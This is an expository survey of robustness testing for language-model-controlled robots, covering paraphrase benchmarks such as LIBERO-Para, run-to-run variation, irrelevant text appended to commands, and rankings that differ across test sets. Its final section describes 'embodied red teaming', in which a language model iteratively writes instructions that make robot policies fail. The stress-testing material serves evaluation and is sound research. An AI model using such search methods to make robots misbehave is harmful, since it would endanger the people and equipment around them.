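# Measuring how stable language-model robots are under rephrased instructions and over long tasks

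## How language models control robots and what stability means

A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language contains at least one large neural network, which its developers trained on text, usually together with images, and then connected to cameras and motors. When someone types or says a request such as "turn on the stove", the software converts the sentence and the camera images into arm movements. Nobody has to write a separate program for each task, but the robot's behaviour depends on how the request is worded, and people word the same request in many ways. It also depends on chance inside the model, where the objects are and what the robot has already done. "Stability" can mean that behaviour stays consistent when any one of these varies, and a robot can be stable in one respect and erratic in another.

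### Two ways to turn on a stove

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. If the instruction is "turn on the stove", the software feeds the network that sentence, the current images and the robot's joint readings. The network returns a short series of movements, such as shifting the gripper forward, lowering it and rotating the wrist. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the knob has turned or time runs out. *τ₀-VLA* (2026), a paper on a robot model of that name, calls this direct execution, because the network receives the full original instruction at every step. The system never writes down intermediate steps, such as finding the knob and then grasping it, so a tester cannot read the network's plan, if it has one.

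A language-model planner instead splits an instruction into steps and hands each step to a separate controller, skill or tool. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "get a glass of water" becomes "move to the table" and "grab the glass". For the stove, a planner might write "reach for the knob" and then "turn the knob". The low-level policy is the component that produces the movements for one such short step, and it is often a VLA itself.

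*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the loop that these systems share. The planner receives the user's instruction, the current image and some record of the episode so far, and outputs one short command. The low-level policy acts on that command through many small movements until a stopping rule returns control to the planner, which writes the next command. The rule can be a timer, a detector that checks whether the step is complete, or a duration that the planner predicts. Predicted durations worked worst, probably because the low-level policy's randomness makes it hard to predict how long a step will take. For timers, Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds.

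A language model can also control a robot without sending steps to a learned policy. Code as Policies, an early planner, wrote short programs that called the robot's control functions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, three camera views and a command for setting the target position, angle and opening of either gripper. Conventional motion-planning software planned the path to each target. On the stove task, such a system would produce a series of gripper targets around the knob. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) calls this "Direct" control, and "Hybrid" control when a learned policy or whole-body controller also takes part. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for two-armed robots, Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.5%. It ranked above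 all 40 publicly listed robot policies, although Zhang and colleagues had done no robot-specific fine-tuning. The older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of attempts with the same supporting software.

In a VLA, the user's sentence goes straight into the network that moves the arm. In a planner-based system, the planner receives the sentence first and may replace odd phrasing with more standard wording. But the planner also writes commands of its own, so the low-level policy has to handle sentences that no user ever said.

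### Episodes, simulators and the check for success

Tests of these robots consist of episodes. An episode is one attempt at one task from a given starting scene and ends in success, failure or a time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot meets the task's goal conditions.

Most published episodes run in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the arm and the objects and renders the camera images. Tests on real robots are slow, and unsafe actions damaged equipment in Zhang and colleagues' hardware trials. A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the robot succeeded.

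LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), shows how such a check works. A file defines each task. The file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" lists the objects and the small region in which the simulator may place each one. It gives the goal as two conditions that must both hold, Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer). Another task, "turn on the stove", needs only the condition that the stove is on. In the paper's notation a task is a pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and g is a function that assigns 1 to every state that satisfies the goal and 0 to all others. The simulation stops as soon as every condition holds, and in the original experiments it also stopped after 600 steps if the goal had not been met.

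Two other test environments are widely used in this field. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated arm chains of five instructions, worded in ways absent from the training data, and scores each instruction by how the state of the environment has changed. SIMPLER, from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), imitates common real robot set-ups so that researchers can test policies trained on real recordings without the physical robot. Li and colleagues call any simulator an imperfect proxy. They aim for simulated tests to rank policies in the same order as real tests, but do not expect the success rates to match.

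Some benchmarks also award partial credit. RoboDojo's score runs from 0 to 100 and counts intermediate stages on many tasks, which is why Astra's score of 29.0 is higher than its success rate.

### Four sources of variation

Two attempts at the same task can end differently for four reasons. To measure the effect of any one of them, researchers have to hold the other three constant or average over them.

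A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the required outcome unchanged, as with "turn on the stove", "fire up the stove" and "could you turn on the stove?" *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bases its paraphrase test on ten LIBERO tasks that all begin from an identical scene. The stove, the wine bottle and the cabinet are present every time, so the robot can tell which task the person wants only from the instruction.

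The model itself can also introduce randomness. Many policies output a probability distribution over movements, and the software draws one movement from it. Language models usually pick their words in a similar way. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, does not remove all of this variation. *WorldToken* (2026) reports evaluating each of 50 trained policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The gap between a policy's best and worst success rate had a median of 1.39 percentage points and reached 4.09. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that one trained policy on a low-cost arm got different scores in repeated tests on the same ten object placements. The paper separates this re-test variation from the differences that appear when a developer trains the policy again on the same demonstrations. Someone who has installed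 one trained robot has to deal only with the re-test variation.

The scene also matters, sometimes a great deal. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra through eight rounds of RoboDojo, with a new arrangement of objects for every task in each round. On 23 of the 42 tasks, the robot succeeded in some rounds and failed in others. A partial result earned at most half marks, so a single near miss could shift a task's score by 50 points or more. Wang and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to tasks that the model solves on some layouts but not others. This is plausible, but every round also involved fresh randomness in the model, and the eight rounds alone cannot separate its effect from that of the layout.

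The last source is the history that builds up during a task. Part of it is physical, since the robot has already moved things. The rest is the record of earlier images, commands and results that the software passes back to the model. The official RoboDojo software for Astra keeps only the images from the last two observations. When Wang and colleagues moved the episode into a different session program and kept every image, the score rose from 29.7 to 34.7. Switching programs without keeping the full history brought no gain. But Hu and colleagues found that a planner directing a VLA did about as well with one step of history as with the whole episode. How much a long record helps seems to depend on the system.

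Test software can mix up these sources without anyone noticing. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a study of bugs in robot benchmarks, found that in RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, an episode's seed does not control the choice of instruction, so the same scene can have different instructions in two runs. The position of background clutter can also depend on how many episodes the program has already run. A tester who believes only the policy has changed may therefore be comparing runs with different scenes and instructions.

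### Three kinds of stability, and correctness

Prompt sensitivity is how much a robot's behaviour or success changes when only the wording of its instruction changes. For success, it is the spread of p(w, s) across paraphrases w in a fixed starting scene s, where p(w, s) is the probability that the robot succeeds, taken over the randomness in the model. A robot that turns on the stove in 19 of 20 attempts when told "turn on the stove", but in only 9 of 20 when told "turn on the hob", appears highly sensitive.

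Run-to-run consistency is how alike the robot's results and actions are when the same instruction is repeated in the same scene. Suppose someone gives the same command ten times, resetting the kitchen exactly before each attempt. A robot that turns the knob seven times and misses it three times has poor consistency, while one that misses every time has perfectly consistent results.

Long-horizon consistency is whether a robot pursues its goal, tracks the state of the task and obeys the constraints over many steps. For example, a robot might be told to put the bowl in the drawer, close the drawer and turn on the stove without moving the pan. If it reopens the drawer to look for the bowl it has just stored, it has lost track of the state of the task. It might also turn on the stove but push the pan aside, which breaks a constraint. Robots usually succeed less often on longer tasks, but a success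 rate alone does not show which of these errors they made.

Prompt sensitivity and poor run-to-run consistency are easy to confuse. If a robot succeeds with probability p = 0.7 under every wording, a tester who tries two wordings once each will see one succeed and the other fail with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The tester may well conclude that the wording caused the difference.

A robot can have any of these properties and still do the wrong thing. If it ignored its instructions and always pushed the plate towards the stove, it would have no prompt sensitivity, but it would fail every request except the one for that action. Real systems show milder versions of this problem. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a VLA trained further on demonstrations of picking up objects became better at grasping but picked up the green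 cube when the instruction named the purple one.

A robot can follow the same instruction correctly with different actions. In *Let's Talk About Language!*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues quote the LIBERO instruction "Put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket". It doesn't specify which item goes first, and a goal check based only on the items' final positions accepts either order. The gripper may also approach from the left or the right. Mees and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations often show only one of many ways to do a task. A measure that compares movements with a single reference path will therefore count legitimate alternatives as instability.

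Checking only the final state has the opposite weakness. If the arm knocks over the wine bottle on the way to the stove, the episode still counts as a success unless someone has written a condition about the bottle. Two robots can also get the same score while behaving differently, for example when one closes its gripper on nothing and the other drops what it has picked up. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had a separate model review the videos and action logs and count such events.

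### Why fixed wording in training leaves robots exposed

A VLA usually starts from a vision-language model whose training text contains many words for a stove. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on recordings of a robot at work. A particular kitchen or laboratory may have only a few dozen recordings per task. LIBERO supplies 50, with one fixed instruction for each task.

Under these conditions, the network can do well in training without using the meaning of the sentence. With ten tasks, it only has to distinguish ten sentences. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023 in networks much simpler than today's VLAs, where encoding the full task description gave no better performance than encoding only a task identifier. In the ten tasks that Kim and colleagues used, every object has exactly one name, so the stove is never called a "hob" or "range". More broadly, *Robust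 Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) notes that current fine-tuning methods overfit heavily to the small fine-tuning dataset, and *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that such overfitting can overwrite the general knowledge the model started with.

The large datasets that developers use for general robot training are not much richer in language. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted the instructions in five datasets used for VLAs and compared them with others.

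| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (VLA) | over 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay (VLA) | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| BRIDGE (VLA) | over 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table (VLA) | over 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| LIBERO (VLA) | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| ALFRED (robotics, with a focus on language) | over 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |
| Alpaca (text instructions for language models) | over 53,000 | 52,996 | 18,141 |

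Fewer than 2% of the instructions in each VLA dataset are distinct. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a robot needs many recordings of the same command and each recording repeats the sentence. The small vocabulary is a more serious weakness. RT-1's instructions use only 49 words, which don't include "turn", "stove" or "not". They often describe bananas being "picked" but never "moved", so a network could largely predict the verb from the noun and learn to ignore the verb. Across the robot datasets, fewer than 2% of instructions contain negations or conditionals, yet people use these forms to set limits, as in "don't use the front burner".

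Wanna and colleagues use these figures to describe the data and do not claim that narrow language causes fragile robots, but other results fit that explanation. When Kim and colleagues rephrased the instructions, the success rates of fine-tuned VLAs fell by 22 to 52 percentage points. Hu and colleagues compared three low-level policies under the same planner, and the one fine-tuned on demonstrations from the test simulator did worst, especially on long tasks. They think fine-tuning probably weakened its ability to follow slightly rephrased instructions. If they are right, giving the robot the same command every time offers limited protection, because the planner may still word its steps differently from one run to the next.

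One remedy is to have a vision-language model write extra paraphrased instructions for existing recordings, as *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) does. Systems such as Astra under Direct control are not fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, so they avoid this source of prompt sensitivity. But neither that nor a high success rate on standard instructions shows that they are less sensitive to wording overall.

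## Testing robots with sets of rephrased instructions

Researchers usually measure prompt sensitivity by giving the robot each paraphrase from a fixed list, in the same starting scene, and comparing the success rate with the rate under the original instruction. The difference, in percentage points, is the paraphrase drop. It depends heavily on who wrote the list and how.

### Building a paraphrase test

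A tester first needs tasks that the robot cannot guess from the scene. LIBERO's ten-task suites differ in this respect. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the VLA OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still did the one that fitted the scene. On the LIBERO-Object suite it still fetched the right item 96% of the time, so a paraphrase could hardly lower its success there. On LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks all share one starting scene, the wrong instruction reduced success to zero. Paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal and by at most 3 points, within the noise, on the other suites.

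Most testers then ask a language model to reword the instructions, and a few collect rewordings from people. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) instead used Google Translate to translate LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, which changes the words but should keep the task the same.

Researchers then have to check that each rewording still describes the same task. They often use a second language model for this, but it misses some errors. In Li and colleagues' study, one team member read 240 paraphrases that a language-model judge had approved and decided that 78 of them (32%) changed the task.

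The tester keeps the trained network, object positions, time limit and goal check the same for every wording, and ideally runs each wording from the same list of starting states. Even then, results vary somewhat between runs. Li and colleagues ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice on 500 identical starting states with the same instructions, and the outcome differed in 4% of episodes. They calculate that a test of this size cannot detect a difference smaller than 2.6 points.

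Finally, the tester averages success over the list and subtracts it from the original rate:

paraphrase drop = success rate (original wording) − average success rate (paraphrases)

A plain average gives every sentence equal weight, however often or rarely people would say it.

### LIBERO-Para

The most detailed test of this kind is LIBERO-Para, which Kim and colleagues built on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. They varied the object's name and the wording of the action separately. For the object, they added a word to the name ("the gas stove") or replaced it with a synonym, either a general one ("the cooker") or one that fits only in context ("the cooktop"). They changed the wording of the action in ten ways, ranging from an extra adverb to a hint. The success rates below are averages over all seven robot configurations in the study, and they include both instructions that keep the object's name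 and instructions that change it.

| Change to the action | Example | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Turn on the stove | 82.7 |
| Added word | Carefully turn on the stove | 70.1 |
| Synonym that fits in context | Switch on the stove | 64.7 |
| General synonym | Fire up the stove | 66.5 |
| Two linked actions | Go to the stove and turn it on | 57.3 |
| Added subordinate clause | Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot | 62.7 |
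| Statement of need | I need the stove turned on | 58.6 |
| Polite request | Could you turn on the stove? | 64.2 |
| Request for permission | May I have the stove turned on? | 57.3 |
| Question | Is the stove heating up? | 48.1 |
| Hint | The stove is still off | 48.4 |

There are 43 types of rephrasing. Three reword only the object, ten reword only the action, and 30 combine an object change with an action change. Most types have close to 100 sentences, for a total of 4,092. Of these, 2,963 (72%) change both parts, so the headline scores mostly reflect these harder cases. When Kim and colleagues only added a word such as "carefully" to the action, without changing the object's name, the robots succeeded about 91% of the time.

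Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the action and object rewordings separately. Further calls to the same model checked the rewordings, merged them into full sentences and checked those sentences. Kim and colleagues then ran each sentence with five random seeds on each configuration, for a total of about 143,000 episodes.

| Configuration | Original wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Drop (points) | Object name kept (%) | Object renamed (%) |
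|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| π0.5, language part frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 |

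VLA-Adapter had the second-highest score on the original wording and the largest drop. Training OpenVLA-OFT on a wider range of tasks made almost no difference, presumably because each extra task also came with one fixed sentence. The score of π0.5 dropped more when its language part was frozen during fine-tuning, although freezing might have been expected to preserve its broader vocabulary. Kim and colleagues also propose a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success on sentences further from the original.

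Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 46.8% for VLA-Adapter, nearly the same as Kim and colleagues' 46.3%. SmolVLA, a small model, did much worse in their tests, falling from 72.0% on the original instructions to 4.5% on LIBERO-Para. The large drops are therefore unlikely to come from one laboratory's software.

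### Renamed objects and wrong paths

In every configuration, robots scored between 19.8 and 51.0 points lower when the instruction renamed the object than when it kept the object's name. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because few actions suit each object. A robot that recognises the word "stove" can guess that it should turn something on, but if it doesn't recognise "range", it can infer little from the verb about where to go. Changing a single noun can be enough to cause failure. In one example from *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), π0.5 turned on the stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

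Li and colleagues instructed their paraphrase generator to keep every object reference. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on their paraphrases and about 33 on LIBERO-Para, although the tasks were the same. But the original OpenVLA, an older and weaker model, lost 36.8 points even with the object names intact. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, it lost 14.8 points when Li and colleagues swapped individual words and 48.0 when they restructured the sentence. Changes to object names seem to be the main problem for the stronger models, while a weaker one can fail on almost any unfamiliar sentence.

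Kim and colleagues also examined whether robots that failed had attempted the right task and fumbled it, or had gone somewhere else. They recorded the gripper's path in every episode and averaged the successful paths for each task. They then used dynamic time warping, which can match paths travelled at different speeds, to measure how far each failed path lay from that average. A failure counted as "near" if its path was no further from the average than that of the most unusual successful episode. In the seven configurations, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures lay further away than that, and Kim and colleagues conclude that paraphrases mainly disrupt the choice of task. Stricter cut-offs raised these shares.

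This method shows that the arm left the successful path, but not that it was carrying out one of the other nine tasks. It may have wandered, or missed the knob early and then drifted away. Yin and Zhang's experiments also suggest that the network often still represents the right task internally, perhaps even when the arm goes to the wrong place. They compared the movements predicted for a paraphrase with those predicted for all ten original instructions in the same view. The correct task was the closest match in 67.5% of cases for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, against 10% by chance. When they replaced the paraphrase's internal features in VLA-Adapter with those of the original instruction, just before the last stage that produces the movement, success rose from 60% to 96%.

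### Human wording and irrelevant remarks

A language model wrote all the rephrased instructions in LIBERO-Para, and people may phrase things differently. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) collected rewordings from paid crowdworkers who had passed an English test. The workers got almost no guidance beyond being asked to put the text in their own words and keep its meaning. Five people rephrased each instruction, and experts removed any version that changed the task.

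The study covered four models on LIBERO and one, LLARP, in Habitat 2.0, a simulator where the robot also has to move around a home. Human paraphrases lowered success in every case. The drop was usually between about 7 and 29 points, but UniAct lost 42 points on LIBERO-Object and MoDE lost only 5 on LIBERO-Long. The paraphrases had a wider vocabulary than the original commands and often included polite words such as "please" and "could". Each LIBERO success rate comes from 150 episodes, so its margin of error can reach eight points either way.

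Moskalenko and colleagues also had the DeepSeek V3 language model write paraphrases from a similar prompt. On LIBERO-Goal, these were slightly harder for the robots than the human paraphrases. In Habitat, LLARP scored 97.4% on DeepSeek's paraphrases and 83.7% on the human ones, because people varied their descriptions of places and actions more. Machine-written paraphrases are therefore not a dependable substitute for human ones, since they can overstate or understate how well a robot handles rephrasing.

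The second half of the study left the command unchanged and added irrelevant text before or after it. Some additions were random remarks of different lengths, and others resembled robot commands or mentioned objects in the scene. GPT-4.1 wrote the additions and experts checked them. The first three results columns below are for LIBERO-Goal and the last is for Habitat, where the remarks were worded slightly differently.

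| Text | LIBERO example | OpenVLA (%) | UniAct (%) | π0 (%) | LLARP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original command | put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 77.5 | 67.5 | 91.5 | 98.3 |
| Human paraphrase | move the bottle of wine to the top of the cabinet | 58.2 | 41.7 | 78.5 | 83.7 |
| One extra word | moreover | 67.6 | 62.5 | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| Short remark | nostalgia strikes after dinner | 43.5 | 39.5 | 77.9 | 90.8 |
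| Long remark | the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy | 18.9 | 28.5 | 44.8 | 60.7 |
| Description of an object | padlock are made of metal | 30.4 | 30.5 | 68.8 | 89.8 |
| Impossible command | bite into the soft plum | 28.0 | 28.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Location of another object | the bowl is in the basket | 25.5 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 46.2 |

Adding a long remark about the weather to an instruction hurt performance far more than a human paraphrase did. Among remarks of similar length, those that resembled a command or named a location usually did more harm than random ones. In one Habitat episode, the robot was told to find a lid and move it to the black table, and the extra text mentioned an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, found no lid and began picking up unrelated objects around the home.

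The LIBERO versions had no punctuation, to match the style of the training commands. A listener would normally hear a pause between "the bowl is in the basket" and the command that follows, so these figures may overstate the effect of ordinary chatter. First asking a language model to remove the irrelevant text worked well for random remarks but less well for remarks that resembled commands.

### Two tests, two rankings

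In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared six publicly released systems on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the camera, lighting and object layout. The tasks are the same simulated household ones, and "Industrial" refers to the companies that released some of the systems. Four systems are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also learn to predict video or how the scene will change.

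Wang and colleagues ran each system three times with the same settings, using seeds 1, 7 and 42. Each run consisted of 2,000 ordinary LIBERO episodes, 4,092 from LIBERO-Para and 10,030 from LIBERO-Plus. They also graded the evidence for each system. Results graded "protocol-faithful" (PF) follow the official evaluation procedure closely enough for strict comparison. Results graded "near-reproduction" (NR) or "pending verification" (PV) do not yet qualify, and Wang and colleagues list them only for coverage.

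| System | Grade | Ordinary LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) | LIBERO-Plus, language part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | NR | 97.92 | 82.24 | 91.09 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | PV | 98.10 | 75.73 | 89.02 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | PF | 97.88 | 74.26 | 83.88 |
| π0.5 | PF | 96.52 | 71.33 | 85.97 |
| Cosmos Policy | PV | 97.63 | 70.50 | 89.07 |
| FastWAM | PF | 96.55 | 51.16 | 66.99 |

The best and worst systems are 1.58 points apart on the ordinary tasks and 31.08 points apart on LIBERO-Para. Among the three PF systems alone, the gaps are 1.36 and 23.10 points, so the contrast does not depend on the weaker evidence. A buyer would see no reason in the ordinary scores to prefer GR00T-N1.7 to FastWAM, although FastWAM fails on almost half of the paraphrases. Robustness to visual changes was also a poor predictor of LIBERO-Para success, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 across the six systems.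 The scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within 0.3 points of those Kim and colleagues reported.

LIBERO-Plus also has a set of reworded instructions, in the last column, and it puts the systems in a different order. Cosmos Policy is second there and fifth on LIBERO-Para, while GR00T-N1.7 rises from fifth to third. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two orderings as a number from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With n systems and a difference d between each system's two ranks, it is

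ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Going down the table, the differences are 0, 1, 2, 0, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.60.

This correlation is fragile because Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 differ by 0.05 points on the LIBERO-Plus language test, less than either system varies between runs. If they swapped places, the correlation would be 0.77. The same systems rank first and last on both tests, and the order differs in the middle. Leaving out the weaker evidence would not remove this difference, because the two best PF systems also change places, with π0.5 ahead on LIBERO-Plus and GR00T-N1.7 ahead on LIBERO-Para.

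Success rates also differ between test sets. π0.5 scored 86% on LIBERO-Plus and 71% on LIBERO-Para, so it would meet a buyer's requirement of 85% success on reworded instructions on the first but not the second. In Yin and Zhang's results, the choice of sentences matters even more. They wrote one paraphrase by hand for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as "switch the stove on", and π0.5 scored 90% on these, against 96% on the originals. The same model scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Para. A claim that a robot is "90% robust to language" therefore means little without the list of sentences, or at least a description of how they were produced.

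### When a rewording stops being the same instruction

Rephrasing an instruction as a hint or question may change the required outcome. LIBERO-Para counts "Is the stove heating up?" as a request to turn on the stove, but someone might ask this because they are worried they left it on, and turning it on would be the opposite of what they want. "The stove is still off" could be a complaint or a reassurance. A person would look at the situation or ask, but the VLAs in these tests can only respond by moving.

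Kim and colleagues asked fifteen annotators whether the original and the paraphrase in each of 205 randomly chosen pairs would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority said yes for 204 pairs. At least 12 annotators said yes for 183, and the paraphrases in the other 22 were mostly suggestions, statements and indirect requests. However, the annotators always saw the original instruction beside the paraphrase, which makes a hint much easier to interpret. A stricter check would show people only the scene and the paraphrase, and ask which of the ten tasks the speaker wants. It would also give a human success rate to compare with the robot's.

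Some of the new names for objects are also questionable. One LIBERO-Para instruction is "put the cheese spread in the vessel", in a scene that contains both a bowl and a wine bottle. If a word could refer to two objects, the robot may fail because the instruction is ambiguous.

Unfair sentences do not explain most of the drop, however. Questions and hints make up 757 of the 4,092 sentences, and leaving them out would raise average success across the seven configurations only from about 60% to about 63%, judging by the published averages. Li and colleagues recalculated their results using only the paraphrases their human reader accepted, and every drop stayed within its original margin of error. Whether the reader accepted a paraphrase did not predict how much it hurt the robot's performance, and the models fail on clear rewordings as well as questionable ones.

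The distinction between direct rewordings and indirect requests matters more when someone has to decide what the robot should do. A developer can reasonably require a kitchen robot to treat "turn on the hob" and "turn on the stove" alike. For hints, the developer would first have to choose whether the robot should act, wait or ask for confirmation. Reporting the two separately would let readers apply their own standard, and LIBERO-Para's categories already make this possible.

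People also leave details out of instructions. In an experiment on the single task of moving an apple to a pan, *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gave π0.5 the instruction "Put the apple away", and the arm moved around without aiming for the apple. Ignoring the apple is a failure by any standard, but the instruction does not mention the pan, so it is underspecified rather than a paraphrase. To study how people describe tasks in their own words, *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) showed 50 students videos of a robot completing 15 tasks and had them write an instruction for each. None of the students had worked with robots, and they saw no task names or suggested vocabulary. The resulting 750 instructions should be closer to everyday speech than rewordings of a written command, but a tester who uses them has to decide whether each one contains enough information.

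A fixed list also becomes less useful as a test once developers train on similar sentences. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a model trained on 105 to 117 paraphrases of each LIBERO-Goal instruction, including one that calls the bowl a "round dish you'd eat soup or cereal from". Kim and colleagues avoided training on paraphrases because machine-written training sentences could overlap with the test. Such training can bring real improvement. Li and colleagues used it to reduce OpenVLA's drop on LIBERO-Goal from 36.8 to 4.0 points, and on LIBERO-Spatial it also helped with phrasings they had withheld from training. But language models from one vendor wrote both the training and the withheld phrasings, and Li and colleagues consider human-written phrasings the stronger test.

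### Planners and physical robots

All the results so far come from models that receive the reworded sentence directly. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) instead reworded the commands that three language-model planners sent to a low-level policy on RoboCasa 365, a simulated household benchmark. Rephrasing changed the success rate of a baseline policy by up to 4.2 points, and that of a policy trained on more varied descriptions of each movement by at most 0.9 points. Both effects are much smaller than those on LIBERO-Para, perhaps because the language model that rephrased the commands was not told to produce hints or unusual names. The experiment used a single seed, and the best success rate was only 49%, so it is weak evidence that planners solve the problem.

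Very few paraphrase tests have used physical robots. Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues worked only in simulation, and Moskalenko and colleagues relied mainly on simulators because they considered it unsafe to provoke erratic behaviour in a real robot. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) included paraphrases among 19 changes to simulated tasks. With two arms, π0.5 lost 64% of its original success rate under paraphrase. They then repeated seven of their test conditions on a real arm, using a different model and 20 trials for each task and condition. One of these removed the instruction, but none reworded it.

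Yin and Zhang ran a small physical test with six pick-up and stacking tasks in one shared scene and one new paraphrase for each task. The standard VLA-Adapter made the same motion whatever the instruction was, and succeeded in 0% of attempts with both the original and the reworded instructions. A version with a separate language encoder, which Yin and Zhang designed to resist rewording, succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original instructions and 40% with the reworded ones. The standard model's robustness can't be judged from this test, because it never succeeded with the original instructions. The modified version's ten-point drop is based on six paraphrases and could easily be due to chance.

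The shortage is partly due to the time that tests on real robots take. At one minute per attempt, a single pass through LIBERO-Para on a real arm would take 68 hours, not counting the time needed to put the objects back in place. A laboratory could test a smaller sample of the sentences, but nobody has yet shown that the performance drops seen in simulation also occur on real robots.

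## Finding the words that change the outcome, and checking that the robot listens

With a fixed list such as LIBERO-Para, from Kim and colleagues, testers give every robot the same sentences, so they can compare the scores. In a search, the tester tries sentences on one robot and uses the results to choose what to try next. A search can find a damaging word that no list included. However, the robot's success rate on the sentences found this way is a poor guide to everyday use, because the search selects sentences that are hard for it.

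### Searching for instructions that fail

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) ran an early search of this kind in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. They gave GPT-4o, a language model that also reads images, a picture of the scene and a short task name, and it wrote a batch of ordinary instructions for the task. The robot attempted each one in simulation. They then added the instructions it had failed on to the prompt as examples, and GPT-4o wrote another batch.

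On CALVIN, the policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded with 90% of the training instructions, about 67% of simple rephrasings and 53% of the instructions from the search. Another policy, GR-1, also often failed on the instructions from the search, although the search had used only 3D-Diffuser's results. OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76% of attempts with the benchmark's wording and in 31% with GPT-4o's, even without any rounds of feedback.

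The prompt calls for instructions that describe the task correctly, but no later step checks whether they do. Karnik and colleagues' list of the hardest instructions includes "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" for a task labelled push_into_drawer. If the label is right, the instruction omits the object to be pushed into the drawer, so the failure is hardly the robot's fault.

These instructions also differ from the originals in several ways at once, so a tester can't tell which word caused the failure. Watts and Cui looked for instructions that differ by a single edit. They tested π0 on tabletop tasks in SIMPLER and π0.5 on LIBERO. The π0 model had already been trained on rephrased instructions, so its results show the sensitivity that remains after that usual remedy.

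They first had a language model write many rephrasings of each task and ran these in simulation. From the results, a language model proposed small sets of phrases that differ by one edit. Watts and Cui then ran each phrase 72 times on π0 (24 object layouts, three attempts each) or 50 times on π0.5 (one attempt on each of 50 layouts). They compared the best and worst phrase in each set with a two-proportion z test:

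z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is their average and n is the number of attempts per phrase. If the wording made no difference, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. For π0.5's results with "switch on the stove" (100%) and "switch on the hot plate" (2%), z = 0.98/0.10 = 9.8, which effectively rules out chance.

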